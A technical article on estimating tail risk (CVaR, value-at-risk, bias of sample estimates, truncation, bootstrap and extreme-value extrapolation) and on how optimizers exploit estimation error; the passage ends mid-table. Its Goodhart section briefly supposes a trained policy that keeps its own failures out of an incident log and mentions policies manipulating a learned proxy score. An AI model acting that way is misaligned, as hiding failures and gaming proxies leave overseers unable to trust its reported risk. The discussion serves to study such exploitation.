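# Errors in estimates of tail risk, and optimizers that exploit them

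## Tail risk, its estimates, and the question of exploitation

Tail risk is the risk of rare, severe outcomes, such as a market crash, a flood that overtops a dam, or the one run in ten thousand in which an automated controller does something disastrous. Banks and insurers measure it because regulators require them to hold capital against it. Engineers apply the same mathematics to power grids, and machine-learning researchers use it to train systems to limit how badly they behave in the worst cases.

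Severe outcomes are rare, so data on them is scarce, and any estimate of tail risk may be far off. The problem gets worse when someone chooses the course of action with the lowest estimated risk, because the choice then depends partly on the error in the estimates. This may only make the error larger, or, worse, it may also change where the harm falls, concentrating it in outcomes the estimate leaves out.

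### Loss, quantile and CVaR

A policy is whatever someone chooses or trains, such as an AI controller, a decision rule or a portfolio of assets. Its loss is a random number that measures the harm or cost of one run, with larger values being worse. The tail fraction, alpha (α), is the share of outcomes in the worst tail under study, for instance 0.05. Much of the finance literature uses the complement, called the confidence level, so an α of 0.05 corresponds to a confidence level of 95%.

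Two summaries of the tail are common. The quantile, which banks call value-at-risk (VaR), is the loss that a run exceeds with probability α. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), or expected shortfall, is the average loss over the worst α share of outcomes.

Suppose a policy has ten equally likely outcomes, with losses of 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 9 and 30. The mean loss is 6. At α = 0.2, the worst outcomes are 9 and 30, so the quantile (VaR) is 5, which exactly two outcomes exceed, and the CVaR is the mean of those two, 19.5. If the 30 becomes 300, the quantile stays at 5 but the CVaR rises to 154.5. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, consider this insensitivity a very serious shortcoming of VaR, since it doesn't show how large the losses beyond the threshold might be.

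The same paper gives a rule for when the worst share does not contain a whole number of outcomes. At α = 0.15, the worst share contains one and a half outcomes, so the 30 counts fully and the 9 counts half, which gives 34.5 / 1.5 = 23. At α = 0.1 or below, the CVaR is the largest loss, 30. If the ten numbers are only a sample of the policy's runs, the same calculation gives the empirical CVaR, which can never exceed the worst loss in the sample.

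A designer who fears catastrophe would want CVaR rather than the mean, because the mean can favor a policy whose worst runs are very bad. The policy above has a mean cost of 6, so it ranks ahead of a policy that costs 7 on every run, but it ranks behind that policy by CVaR at α = 0.2, with 19.5 against 7. Rockafellar (2007), in *Coherent Approaches to Risk in Optimization Under Uncertainty*, argues that expectations suit long-run operation, where ups and downs can average out, and asks who would be satisfied with a building that is safe on average. Deo and Murthy (2023), in *Importance Sampling for Minimization of Tail Risks*, add that a few unacceptable losses early on can make it hard to continue at all, even if an upturn would eventually have come.

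The obvious alternative is to plan for the single worst case, but this gives all the weight to the most extreme outcome, however unlikely, and as Rockafellar points out, there may be no structure that withstands every conceivable storm or earthquake. CVaR ranges from the mean, at α = 1, to the worst case, which it approaches as α shrinks towards zero.

### The Rockafellar-Uryasev formula

CVaR became a practical target for optimization through a formula that Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, derived for continuous distributions and later extended to discrete ones. For a random loss X,

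CVaR = min over t of { t + E[(X − t)⁺] / α }

Here (X − t)⁺ is the amount by which the loss X exceeds a threshold t, or zero if it does not, and E denotes the expected value. The quantity minimized over t is the threshold plus the average excess divided by α.

The minimum falls at the quantile, for a simple reason. Raising t by a small unit adds one unit to the first term and takes P(X > t)/α units off the second. The two effects balance when the probability of exceeding t is exactly α, which is the definition of the quantile. At that point the expression equals the quantile plus the average overshoot within the worst α share, and that sum is the CVaR. The ten losses confirm it at α = 0.2: a threshold of 3 gives 21, a threshold of 20 gives 25, and a threshold of 5 gives 19.5. (Any threshold between 5 and 9 does equally well here; the quantile is the lowest of them.)

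A solver can minimize over the policy and the threshold together, without finding the quantile first. If the loss is a convex function of the policy, as it is for a portfolio, the joint problem is convex too, so any local minimum is a global one. When the distribution is known only through data, the average over n observed runs replaces the expectation, and for portfolios the problem becomes a linear program.

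So in nearly every application, the solver minimizes the sample version. Deo and Murthy note that its excess term is zero for most observations, and that the number of observations needed grows in proportion to 1/α. With 1,000 runs and α = 0.05, about 50 runs determine the answer. Gotoh, Shinozaki and Takeda (2013), in *Robust portfolio techniques for mitigating the fragility of CVaR minimization*, say that CVaR-minimizing solutions are highly sensitive to estimation error because they depend on a small portion of the scenarios.

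### Perceived risk, actual risk and the gap between them

Perceived risk is the estimated tail risk of the chosen policy, and actual risk is its true tail risk. The risk gap is actual risk minus perceived risk, so it is positive when the estimate understates the true risk.

The terms follow *Robustness in the Optimization of Risk Measures* by Embrechts, Schied and Wang (2018), who call the difference between actual and perceived risk the solvency gap. In their setting, a firm chooses the position with the lowest risk under its best available model of the world, but reality differs from that model. A firm whose capital equals its perceived risk is short by the amount of the gap.

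Both terms of the gap refer to the same policy, so the gap does not measure how far that policy falls short of the best one available. Embrechts and colleagues give the example of an investor who sells a risky asset outright. The resulting loss is a fixed number, so the gap is zero under any model, even if selling was a poor decision.

They also observe that once a regulator adopts a measure, firms optimize against it and end up holding different positions from the ones they would have held under another measure. Earlier comparisons of VaR with expected shortfall missed this effect because they applied both measures to the same position to see which one a small error in the model would change more. An estimator's good record on policies that nobody optimized is therefore weak evidence about its accuracy on policies chosen for their low estimates.

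### Where a gap comes from

Part of the gap between estimated and true tail risk comes from finite sampling, even when the policy is fixed in advance. The empirical CVaR from n runs can be too high or too low, but a short proof shows that it is too low on average.

Selection also causes tail risk to be underestimated. If a designer tests a hundred policies of roughly equal merit and keeps the one with the lowest estimated tail risk, that policy probably ranked first partly because its sample happened to include few of its bad runs. This selection bias, which decision analysts call the optimizer's curse, would occur even if the estimator were right on average for each individual policy.

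Lim, Shanthikumar and Vahn (2009), in *Fragility of CVaR in portfolio optimization*, used a simulation to separate the estimation error for a fixed portfolio from the error that optimization adds. They generated asset returns from a distribution they had specified, so they could calculate the true CVaR of any portfolio. The empirical CVaR fell slightly below the true value for randomly drawn portfolios, and generally fell further below it for portfolios that an optimizer had chosen to minimize empirical CVaR on the same data.

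The remaining source is a change in behavior. Suppose a controller has a loss of 20 in one run out of ten and no loss otherwise, so its CVaR at α = 0.05 is 20. An optimizer finds a variant that avoids these losses with a shortcut that fails once in 100,000 runs, with a loss of 1,000,000. The variant's true CVaR is 200 (an expected loss of 10, divided by 0.05), ten times that of the original. A test of 1,000 runs will miss the failure about 99 times in 100, in which case the estimated CVaR is zero. This is an unsampled failure mode, a kind of severe loss too rare to appear in the data but expected in long use.

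Only this last case is exploitation in the strong sense. Optimization has moved losses from the region the data covers to one it does not, and the actual outcome is worse as a result. This requires some mechanism by which lower visible losses lead to higher hidden ones. Without one, picking the lowest estimate does not change hidden losses on average.

The example requires no intent, and the policy doesn't have to learn anything. A linear-programming solver contains no representation of the estimator's weaknesses, but it would still return the shortcut if the shortcut had the lowest estimated CVaR. A search through a fixed list of candidates can also return the shortcut if the list contains it. In that case, the change in behavior is the difference between the policy that the search returns and the one its owner would otherwise have used.

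Running the chosen policy another 1,000 times after the choice is final can partly distinguish selection bias from exploitation. If the policy's low estimate was due to luck, the new estimate will tend to rise towards the true risk. The shortcut controller will almost certainly score zero again. A held-out test therefore works well against selection bias but poorly against exploitation. In real optimization problems, both can occur together. A portfolio solver that shifts weight between assets may be benefiting from lucky samples while also moving losses into the unseen tail.

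### Goodhart effects

These distinctions overlap with an older set. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart remarked that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people put pressure on it for control purposes. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) uses the term "Goodhart effect" for cases where optimization causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse, and names four kinds: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Here the goal is low actual risk and the proxy is low perceived risk. The scheme does not cover error for a policy fixed in advance, because that error involves no optimization.

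Selection bias is the regressional kind of Goodhart effect. In the simplest model, the proxy equals the goal plus normally distributed noise, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for high noise. Manheim and Garrabrant hold that no inexact measure can avoid this. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems with agents that are part of the world they act on, describes it as seemingly the easiest kind to overcome, by Bayesian correction. The two views are compatible because a correction can remove the expected disappointment but cannot recover the information about which policy was safest.

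A loss distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of a loss above x falls only as a power of x, and estimation errors can have such tails too. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that normally distributed errors produce only a very weak effect. But if the error has a heavier power tail than the goal, proxy and goal become negatively correlated among the highest proxy scores. Selecting harder then gives worse results, even though no policy's behavior has changed. A large risk gap is therefore not proof of exploitation, even when harm comes with it.

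The shortcut controller is an example of the extremal kind, in which optimization leaves the range where the proxy tracked the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant divide this kind into cases where the relationship was learned from too few observations and holds only approximately outside them, and cases where the process differs in the new region, as wind does above the atmospheric boundary layer. Both, like the regressional kind, require only selection. The causal kind requires an intervention. A teacher who alters grades breaks their connection with learning, and a policy that kept its own failures out of the incident log would likewise break the connection between risk and an estimate built on that log. The adversarial kind requires a second party with its own goals, such as a trader who works under a limit computed from VaR.

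It is not always clear whether a trained policy counts as an adversary. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of language models optimized against a learned score, applies the adversarial label when the policy actively manipulates the proxy, and judges the models in its own experiments too weak to do so. The same shortcut could count as extremal or adversarial, depending on what one believes about the system that found it. A forum post, *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, objects that regressional Goodhart hardly resembles what the original law was about, and that any definition wide enough to include it is very broad. Both difficulties are reasons to define exploitation by where the losses go, which can in principle be measured.

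### What each kind of evidence can establish

The four available methods for measuring this exploitation have different limitations. A proof is certain within its assumptions. Embrechts and colleagues can prove that small model errors spoil VaR-optimal positions in whole classes of problems, but not how large the gap between estimated and actual risk is at any particular bank. In a simulation, the researcher knows the true distribution and can calculate the gap and divide it among its sources, as Lim and colleagues did, but the tail is only as realistic as the researcher made it. Experiments on trained systems such as language models involve real behavior that nobody specified in advance. They usually use a much larger sample in place of the true distribution, so they miss failures too rare to appear in that sample. Only observation of banks and lenders covers people who choose policies under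 real financial incentives, but it shows the losses that occurred and not the actual risk.

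## Theory of a fixed policy: why sample estimates of the tail run low

The empirical CVaR is too low on average, even for a policy fixed in advance. The proof is a few lines long and uses only the Rockafellar-Uryasev formula.

### Why the empirical CVaR is biased low

Let h(t) be the quantity that the formula minimizes over the threshold t, and let H(t) be its sample version, with the average over the n observed losses in place of the expected value. The true CVaR is the minimum of h, and the empirical CVaR is the minimum of H. Call t* the threshold at which h reaches its minimum. Then

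E[min H(t)] ≤ E[H(t*)] = h(t*) = CVaR

The inequality holds because, in every sample, the minimum of H over all thresholds is at most the value of H at t*. The equality after it holds because t* does not depend on the data, and the sample average is unbiased at any threshold fixed in advance. So the expected risk gap of a fixed policy is never negative, and it is positive unless t* minimizes H with probability 1.

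For example, suppose a policy fails with probability 0.1, with a loss of 10, and otherwise has no loss. Its CVaR at α = 0.1 is 10. If a tester observes ten runs and holds the threshold at zero, the sample formula gives ten times the number of failures, which averages exactly 10. Minimizing over the threshold moves it to 10 whenever the sample contains two or more failures, which lowers the estimate to 10. But minimization does not raise the estimate of zero from a sample with no failures, which occurs 35% of the time. The mean estimate is therefore about 6.5.

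The proof requires all the runs to have the same distribution, but they need not be independent. *Quantifying and Correcting the Bias in Estimated Risk Measures* (Kim and Hardy, 2007) reaches the same conclusion from a bound on trimmed means that Rychlik proved in 1998. *Bias correction for estimated distortion risk measure using the bootstrap* (Kim, 2010) extends the result to a wider class of risk measures that, like CVaR, give worse outcomes at least as much weight as milder ones.

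*A Note on Nonparametric Estimation of the CTE* (2009) proves that no unbiased estimator of CVaR exists unless the analyst assumes a particular family of distributions. (CTE, for conditional tail expectation, is the actuaries' name for CVaR.) A loss that is 10 with probability p and zero otherwise illustrates why. As p rises from zero, the true CVaR rises linearly, reaches 10 at p = α, and then stays there. The expected value of any estimator based on n independent runs is a polynomial in p. A polynomial cannot have a corner like the one at p = α, so the expected value cannot equal the true CVaR for every p.

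### Quantiles, and two meanings of "unbiased"

The proof relies on CVaR being a minimum. The quantile is the threshold at which that minimum occurs, so the proof does not apply to it, and an empirical quantile can err in either direction.

If losses are exponential with mean 1, the chance of a loss above x is e^(−x), and the true quantile at α = 0.05 is 3.00. With 100 independent runs, the fifth-largest and sixth-largest losses are equally natural estimates of that quantile. The expected value of the k-th largest of n such losses is 1/k + 1/(k+1) + … + 1/n, which gives 3.10 for the fifth-largest and 2.90 for the sixth-largest. The choice between them therefore determines whether the estimate is too high or too low on average.

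The bias also depends on the distribution of losses. For losses spread evenly between 0 and 1, Kim and Hardy calculate biases of −0.0094 for the sixth-largest loss and only +0.0005 for the fifth-largest. They show that the lower of the two conventions underestimates the quantile for many common distributions, including the normal and the exponential. The Fréchet distribution is an exception, since even the lower convention overestimates its extreme quantiles if the tail index is below 1. This exception offers risk managers little reassurance, because the mean loss and the CVaR are both infinite with such a tail.

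Pitera and Schmidt (2016), in *Unbiased estimation of risk*, argue that being right on average is the wrong standard for a risk estimate. They call an estimate unbiased if a firm that sets aside the estimated amount as capital has zero remaining risk when both the future loss and the estimate are treated as random. For a quantile, this means that a new loss exceeds the estimate with probability α, averaged over all the samples the firm might have drawn. The two standards differ because losses are usually denser just below the quantile than just above it, so an underestimate adds more breaches than an equally large overestimate removes.

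If losses are normally distributed, the usual method is to plug the sample mean and standard deviation into the formula for a normal quantile. Pitera and Schmidt show that the firm should instead use the quantile of Student's t-distribution, which has wider tails, and multiply it by √((n+1)/n). With 50 observations and α = 0.05, this puts the estimate 1.69 sample standard deviations above the sample mean, rather than 1.64.

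They tested the correction on daily returns of the NASDAQ-100 index from 1999 to 2014, estimating the 5% quantile from each block of 50 trading days and counting breaches in the following block. Losses exceeded the plug-in estimate on 6.1% of days, the empirical quantile on 6.9%, and the corrected estimate on 5.5%. To separate the effect of estimation from quirks of the market data, they repeated the test 10,000 times on simulated normal data. The average breach rates were 5.7%, 6.7% and 5.0%, in the same order.

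A ranking argument explains the figure for the empirical quantile without assuming normality. If a new loss is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution as n earlier losses, it is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the combined ranking, so it exceeds the k-th largest earlier loss with probability k/(n+1). The empirical quantile in this test lay between the third- and fourth-largest of 50 losses, so the breach rate had to fall between 5.9% and 7.8%.

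By the same argument, a new loss exceeds the fifth-largest of 100 earlier losses with probability 5/101, or 4.95%. The fifth-largest loss is therefore an almost exactly unbiased estimate in Pitera and Schmidt's sense for every continuous distribution, even though its average lies above the true quantile when losses are exponential. At α = 0.001, none of the 100 losses gives such an estimate, because a new loss exceeds even the largest of them with probability 1/101, about ten times α.

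Pitera and Schmidt's definition applies to CVaR too, and they prove that an estimator unbiased in their sense exists for normal losses. This doesn't contradict the impossibility result above, which uses the ordinary meaning of "unbiased" and assumes no family of distributions. Their follow-up paper, *Estimating and Backtesting Risk Under Heavy Tails* (2020), reports that plug-in estimates of both measures systematically understate risk, especially with heavy tails, small samples and high confidence levels.

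### One hundred runs, with light and heavy tails

The bias of the empirical CVaR can also be computed exactly for the exponential losses. An exponential loss that exceeds a threshold does so by 1 on average, so the true CVaR at α = 0.05 is the quantile plus 1, or 4.00. With 100 runs, the empirical CVaR is the mean of the five largest losses. Their expected values are 5.19, 4.19, 3.69, 3.35 and 3.10, which average 3.90, about 0.1 below the true value.

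At α = 0.001, the worst 0.1% of 100 runs is a tenth of one run, so the empirical CVaR equals the largest loss. Its expected value is 5.19, while the true CVaR is 7.91.

Pareto losses, for example, have a heavy tail. They are never below 1 and exceed any x ≥ 1 with probability x^(−a), where a is the tail index. The CVaR of such a loss is a/(a − 1) times its quantile, or three times when a = 1.5. With that index, the quantile at α = 0.001 is 100 and the CVaR is 300, but the largest of 100 losses averages only about 58.

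| Losses | α | True CVaR | Mean estimate from 100 runs | Mean shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 0.05 | 4.00 | 3.90 | 2% |
| Exponential | 0.001 | 7.91 | 5.19 | 34% |
| Pareto, a = 1.5 | 0.05 | 22.1 | 21.6 | 2% |
| Pareto, a = 1.5 | 0.001 | 300 | 58 | 81% |

At α = 0.05 the heavy tail looks no worse than the light one. When the worst share contains several observations, the mean shortfall is approximately

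(1 − α) / (2nf)

where f is the probability density of the loss at the quantile. (This follows from a second-order expansion of h and H around t*.) The approximation gives 0.095 for the exponential losses and 0.47 for the Pareto losses, against exact values of 0.092 and 0.47. Nothing in it depends on the losses beyond the quantile. Two policies with the same density at the quantile have nearly the same mean bias, even if one of them has a far heavier tail.

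The error of the empirical CVaR can depend heavily on the density of losses near the quantile. Bartl and Eckstein (2024), in *Optimal nonparametric estimation of the expected shortfall risk*, prove that the typical error includes a term that shrinks like 1/n and grows as this density falls. The term is present even when losses have a fixed cap, and they say earlier work had missed it. It is large for a policy whose losses are either mild or catastrophic, with little in between.

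Under heavy tails, though, the mean estimate is well above what a tester will typically see. The largest of 100 Pareto losses has a mean of 58 but a median of 28, so in half of all samples the estimate of CVaR at α = 0.001 is below 28, less than a tenth of the true value. Only about one sample in fifty contains a loss above 300, but the huge estimates from these samples raise the mean. With exponential losses, the median of the largest is 4.98, close to the mean of 5.19.

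The Pareto estimate at α = 0.05 has the same weakness, although its mean bias is only 2%. It averages the five largest losses, and the largest of these, with an expected value of 58, contributes more than half of the mean estimate of 21.6. If that loss takes its median value of 28 and the other four take their expected values, the estimate is 15.6, about 30% below the truth. A tester has only one sample, and under heavy tails a typical sample understates the risk by much more than the mean bias.

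### How fast more data helps

With enough data, the error of the empirical CVaR shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/2) if the losses have finite variance and the quantile is well defined. Halving the error then takes four times as many runs.

The normal approximation makes an estimate of tail risk look more reliable than it is. Bartl and Eckstein show that for Pareto losses with a tail index a above 2, the chance that an estimate from n runs misses the truth by a given amount falls no faster than n^(−(a−1)). A single loss must be roughly as large as n to push the estimate up by a fixed amount. The chance of such a loss is about n^(−a) in any one run, and so about n^(−(a−1)) across all n runs. When a is close to 2, doubling the data only about halves the chance of such an error, whereas under the normal approximation it would roughly square that chance, turning one in a thousand into one in a million.

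These rare large errors are overestimates that occur when a sample happens to contain a huge loss. The many samples that contain no such loss give estimates that are too low.

When the tail index a is between 1 and 2, the variance is infinite and the estimate converges more slowly. The largest of n losses is typically around n^(1/a), the level that one run in n exceeds. The empirical CVaR divides the sum of the worst losses by αn, so this one loss contributes about n^(1/a − 1)/α to the estimate. Random variation in that contribution sets the scale of the error, which therefore shrinks like n^(−(1 − 1/a)).

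At a = 1.5, the error shrinks as the inverse cube root of n, so halving it takes eight times the data. At a = 1.2, halving it takes 64 times the data. At a = 1 or below, the true CVaR is infinite, so every finite estimate is too low by an infinite amount.

### Guarantees and what they assume

Rates describe only how the error shrinks as the number of runs grows. Concentration bounds limit the chance that the error exceeds a chosen size ε after a given number of runs. All the available bounds for CVaR assume some restriction on the losses that could occur.

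Brown (2007), in *Large deviations bounds for estimating conditional value-at-risk*, proves that for bounded losses the chance of a given error falls exponentially with n. Thomas and Learned-Miller published sharper inequalities in 2019. Their upper limit on the true CVaR holds for both discrete and continuous losses and requires losses to have an upper bound but not a lower one. But its margin grows like 1/α as the tail fraction α shrinks, while Brown's grows like 1/√α.

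The original paper claimed that this upper limit did not depend on the size of the cap. Thomas (2020) withdrew the claim in *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk Errata*. The limit depends on the cap but not on the floor.

The shortcut controller has a rare loss of 1,000,000 and a true CVaR of 200 at α = 0.05. After 1,000 runs without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence only that failures occur in fewer than about 0.3% of runs. If no loss can exceed 1,000,000, the CVaR could still be as high as 0.003 × 1,000,000 / 0.05, or 60,000. That limit is valid, but it is 300 times the true value, and a controller that never fails would get the same limit. The limit rises in proportion to the cap on losses, and with no cap, the same data are compatible with any CVaR.

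The alternative to a cap is an assumption about the tail. Prashanth, Jagannathan and Kolla (2019), in *Concentration bounds for CVaR estimation*, treat light-tailed losses, where the chance of a loss above x falls at least exponentially. For these, the ordinary empirical CVaR has an exponential guarantee without any cap. For heavier tails, they assume that the average of |X|^p is finite and below a known number u, for some p above 1 and at most 2. They then modify the estimator to ignore very large losses, and prove that

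P(|error| > ε) ≤ 8 exp(−c n (αε)^(p/(p−1)))

where c is a constant that depends on the distribution. If one holds the right-hand side fixed and solves for ε, the error shrinks like n^(−(1 − 1/p)). A Pareto loss with tail index a satisfies the assumption for every p below a, so the bound comes as close as one likes to the rate in the previous section.

Such a bound is hard to use on a real policy because nobody knows c. Troop, Godin and Yu (2021), in *Bias-Corrected Peaks-Over-Threshold Estimation of the CVaR*, call bounds with constants of this kind impractical. They add that the usual large-sample confidence intervals require finite variance, which many heavy-tailed losses lack. A guarantee therefore requires information about the tail that the data do not provide.

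### Truncation

A few huge losses cause the largest errors, so one remedy is to limit their influence. In the modified estimator of Prashanth and colleagues, the i-th run counts only if its loss is below (u·i / log(1/δ))^(1/p), where δ is the chance of failure that the analyst accepts. This limit rises slowly with i, so the estimator excludes very large losses from early runs but includes them in later runs, when there is enough data to reduce their effect.

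In the worked example, this can remove the whole tail. For the Pareto losses with a = 1.5, setting p = 1.25, the middle of the permitted range, requires u to be at least 6. With u = 6 and δ = 0.05, the limit for the hundredth run is about 69. The true quantile at α = 0.001 is 100, so the estimator would discard every loss in the worst 0.1%. The theorem still holds, because it describes how the error shrinks as data accumulate and gives only a weak guarantee at n = 100.

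Bartl and Eckstein split the data into equal blocks and compute the empirical CVaR of each block and of the whole sample. If the whole-sample figure lies within a middle range of the block figures, they keep it. Otherwise they move it to the nearer end of that range. They prove that, for losses with finite variance and a well-behaved quantile, large errors become exponentially unlikely, which is the best any estimator can achieve.

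They also compared the two methods on a million simulated samples of 3,250 Pareto losses each, with tail index 2.2 and α = 0.1. In 13,637 samples, the ordinary empirical CVaR differed from the true value by more than 1, and its highest value was 98.98. The block method had errors that large in 1,568 samples, and its highest value was 7.83.

The guarantee requires far more data than this. With the constants in their proof, which they expect others could improve considerably, it applies only above roughly 5,000/α runs, which is 100,000 runs at α = 0.05 and five million at α = 0.001.

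This kind of stability can make the understatement worse. Bartl and Eckstein note that the estimate is often too low when one narrows the middle range to a single point, the median of the block estimates. Most blocks contain no very large loss, which is also why the median differs from the mean in the Pareto example. Choosing a higher point in the range offsets this for skewed losses but produces an overestimate when the blocks are large and their estimates are nearly symmetric. The right choice depends on how skewed the losses are, which the analyst has to guess.

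Bartl and Eckstein present it as an advantage that their estimate stays accurate even if someone maliciously alters a small share of the data. But an estimator that gives little weight to a few false reports of disaster must also give little weight to a few true ones. The guarantee accounts for this because its error bound is a multiple of the standard deviation, which rare catastrophes increase. For the shortcut controller, the standard deviation is about 63,000, while the CVaR is 200.

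Truncation therefore suits settings where extreme observations are mostly noise, such as recording errors. If they are the harm that the measure is meant to capture, truncation makes the estimate more stable by leaving out part of that harm, and an optimizer that minimizes the truncated estimate incurs no penalty for the omitted losses.

### Bootstrap correction

The bootstrap corrects the bias without discarding anything. An analyst draws many new samples of size n from the original one, with replacement, and computes the empirical CVaR of each. The original sample stands in for the true distribution, so the amount by which the resampled estimates fall short of the original estimate indicates how far the original estimate falls short of the true CVaR. If the original estimate is T and the resampled ones average T*, the corrected estimate is T + (T − T*), or 2T − T*.

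Kim and Hardy studied this for insurers, whose models can be so slow that 1,000 simulated scenarios take more than 20 hours. A correction that reuses the existing scenarios is useful when running more would take too long. They calculate T* with an exact formula, so they don't need to resample. They also prove that if αn is a whole number, T* is below T for any sample, so the correction always raises the estimate. They have no such result for quantiles. *A Note on Nonparametric Estimation of the CTE* instead corrects the estimate using a closed-form expression for the leading term of the bias.

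Any such correction has its own sampling noise. Kim and Hardy point out that it can reduce the bias and still increase the overall error, depending on the distribution. It also targets only the mean bias, which was 2% for the Pareto losses at α = 0.05, and does little about the much larger shortfall in a typical sample.

The correction is more fundamentally limited because every resample consists of losses already observed. At α = 0.001 with 100 runs, the original estimate is the largest observed loss. About 63% of resamples contain that loss, and the rest have a smaller maximum. For exponential losses, the correction raises the mean estimate from 5.19 to about 5.64, still far below the true value of 7.91. For the Pareto losses, it raises the mean from 58 to about 73, while the true value is 300. If losses cannot be negative, the corrected estimate cannot exceed twice the largest loss in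 the sample.

If the shortcut controller never fails during its test, every resample consists of zeros, so the correction is also zero. To estimate losses larger than any observed, an analyst has to assume something about the shape of the tail, as Troop and colleagues do when they fit a curve to the losses above a threshold and extrapolate from it.

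## Theory of extrapolation: estimating losses larger than any observed

A well-known set of Danish fire-insurance data contains 2,156 losses above one million kroner from 1980 to 1990, but only seven above 50 million. Lam and Mottet (2015), in *Tail Analysis without Parametric Models*, consider an insurer pricing a contract that pays out only on losses above 50 million. Seven observations are too few for a reliable average, so the usual approach is to fit a curve to the more numerous smaller losses and extend it. Extreme-value theory, a branch of statistics, justifies a particular choice of curve.

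### The limit theorems

The central limit theorem explains why sums of many independent quantities tend to follow a normal distribution, whatever the distribution of each one. Fisher and Tippett (in 1928) and Gnedenko (in 1943) found a counterpart for maxima. If the largest of n independent losses, suitably shifted and rescaled, settles down to any distribution at all as n grows, that distribution belongs to a single family, the generalized extreme value distributions. The members of the family differ in one number, the shape parameter ξ.

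This result suits data that already consist of maxima, such as the highest river level of each year. With other data, the analyst has to divide the sample into blocks and keep only the largest loss from each, which discards most of the information about large losses.

Balkema and de Haan (in 1974) and Pickands (in 1975) proved a version that uses every loss above a threshold u. Under the same conditions, the amount by which a loss exceeds u approximately follows a generalized Pareto distribution, and the approximation becomes exact in the limit as u rises:

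P(X − u > y, given X > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ sets the typical size of an excess, and ξ sets how quickly very large excesses become rare. A positive ξ gives a power tail with tail index 1/ξ. At ξ = 0 the formula becomes e^(−y/σ), the exponential distribution, and a negative ξ means losses have a maximum. Troop and colleagues note that essentially all commonly used distributions satisfy the conditions.

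### Peaks over threshold

The peaks-over-threshold procedure treats this approximation as exact. The analyst chooses a threshold u, subtracts it from every larger loss, and finds the ξ and σ that make the resulting excesses most probable. Multiplying the fitted curve by the share of runs with losses above u gives the probability of exceeding any level above u, including levels higher than any loss in the sample.

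Let s be the probability of exceeding u divided by the tail fraction α. Setting the probability of a larger loss equal to α and solving for the loss gives

quantile = u + (σ/ξ)(s^ξ − 1)

The CVaR also requires the average excess over this quantile. If excesses over u follow a generalized Pareto distribution, so do excesses over any higher level, with the same ξ and a scale that grows by ξ for each unit the level rises. The mean of such a distribution is its scale divided by 1 − ξ. Adding this mean to the quantile gives

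CVaR = u + σ/(1 − ξ) · [1 + (s^ξ − 1)/ξ]

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 runs have a loss above u = 10, and that the fitted scale is 5. At α = 0.001 the worst share of the sample is a single run, and s is 0.05/0.001 = 50. The estimates then depend heavily on ξ:

| Shape ξ | Quantile | CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 35 |
| 0.2 | 40 | 53 |
| 0.5 | 71 | 141 |
| 0.8 | 147 | 718 |
| 0.9 | 192 | 1,883 |
| 1 | 255 | infinite |

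The CVaR is infinite when ξ is 1 or more because the average excess equals the area under the curve of exceedance probabilities. At ξ = 1, this curve eventually falls like 1/y, so the area between one million and two million is about the same as the area between 1,000 and 2,000, and the total has no limit. For ξ above 1, the factor 1/(1 − ξ) is negative, so a program that applied the formula would return a finite CVaR below the threshold. An optimizer minimizing that number would rank some of the heaviest tails as the safest.

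The data determine ξ only loosely. In large samples, the standard error of the fitted shape is about (1 + ξ)/√k, where k is the number of losses above the threshold. With 50 such losses and ξ = 0.2, it is 0.17, so a 95% interval runs from about −0.13 to 0.53. A sample that gives a CVaR of 53 is therefore also compatible with a CVaR of 141. The fitted scale tends to be low when the fitted shape is high, which offsets part of the error in CVaR. Reducing the standard error of the shape to 0.05 would take nearly 600 losses above the threshold, or about 11,500 runs.

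Extrapolation can still be a large improvement on the sample average. For the Pareto losses with tail index 1.5, the true CVaR at α = 0.001 was 300, but the sample average was below 28 in half of all samples of 100 runs. With the true ξ of 2/3 and the matching scale, the formula gives exactly 300 from any threshold. But if 20 of the 100 losses lie above the threshold, the standard error of ξ is 0.37. The 95% interval then extends from just below zero to 1.4, which includes values for which CVaR is infinite.

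Deo and Murthy (2020), in *Optimizing Tail Risks Using an Importance Sampling Based Extrapolation for Heavy-Tailed Objectives*, use a simpler relation that lets an optimizer train directly on an extrapolated tail. In a heavy tail, moving from a tail fraction α₀ to a smaller one, α, multiplies the CVaR by about (α₀/α)^ξ. The Pareto losses have a CVaR of 22.1 at α₀ = 0.05, so the estimate at α = 0.001 is 22.1 × 50^(2/3), which is again about 300. Because ξ is an exponent, an error in it changes the estimate more the further one extrapolates.

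### Choosing the threshold

Raising the threshold makes the generalized Pareto distribution a more accurate model of the losses above it, but leaves fewer observations to fit it with. Lam and Mottet point out that no theorem establishes how high the threshold must be, so in practice analysts choose it ad hoc.

The choice of threshold can greatly change the estimate. Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *On distributionally robust extreme value analysis*, drew 100 Pareto losses with a true shape of 1/3 and fitted the distribution of block maxima, where block length plays the role of the threshold. The estimated shape was 0.11 with blocks of 5 losses, 0.22 with blocks of 10, and 0.72 with blocks of 15, which left only six maxima. An analyst who did not know the true shape would have had little basis for choosing among these estimates.

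Troop and colleagues split the bias caused by a low threshold into two parts. The first is the difference between the true tail and the best-fitting generalized Pareto distribution. The second is the bias in the estimates of ξ and σ, which arises because the excesses do not quite follow that distribution. Both parts depend on how quickly the true tail approaches a power law, a rate described by another parameter, ρ. When ρ is close to zero, the tail approaches a power law slowly and the bias is large.

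Their correction estimates ρ from a larger share of the sample than the fit uses, calculates the bias that ρ implies in the estimates of ξ and σ, and subtracts that bias. It then subtracts an estimate of the error that remains in the CVaR formula. They prove that the corrected estimate is unbiased in the limit of large samples if ξ is below 1 and the tail meets some regularity conditions, and they derive a confidence interval for it.

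They tested the method on 15 heavy-tailed distributions at α = 0.002, drawing 1,000 samples of 50,000 losses from each. The table gives the mean estimates for three of the distributions, all with ξ of about 2/3, with root-mean-square errors in brackets. A half-t variable is the absolute value of a Student's t variable.

| Losses | True CVaR | Sample average | Uncorrected fit | Corrected fit |
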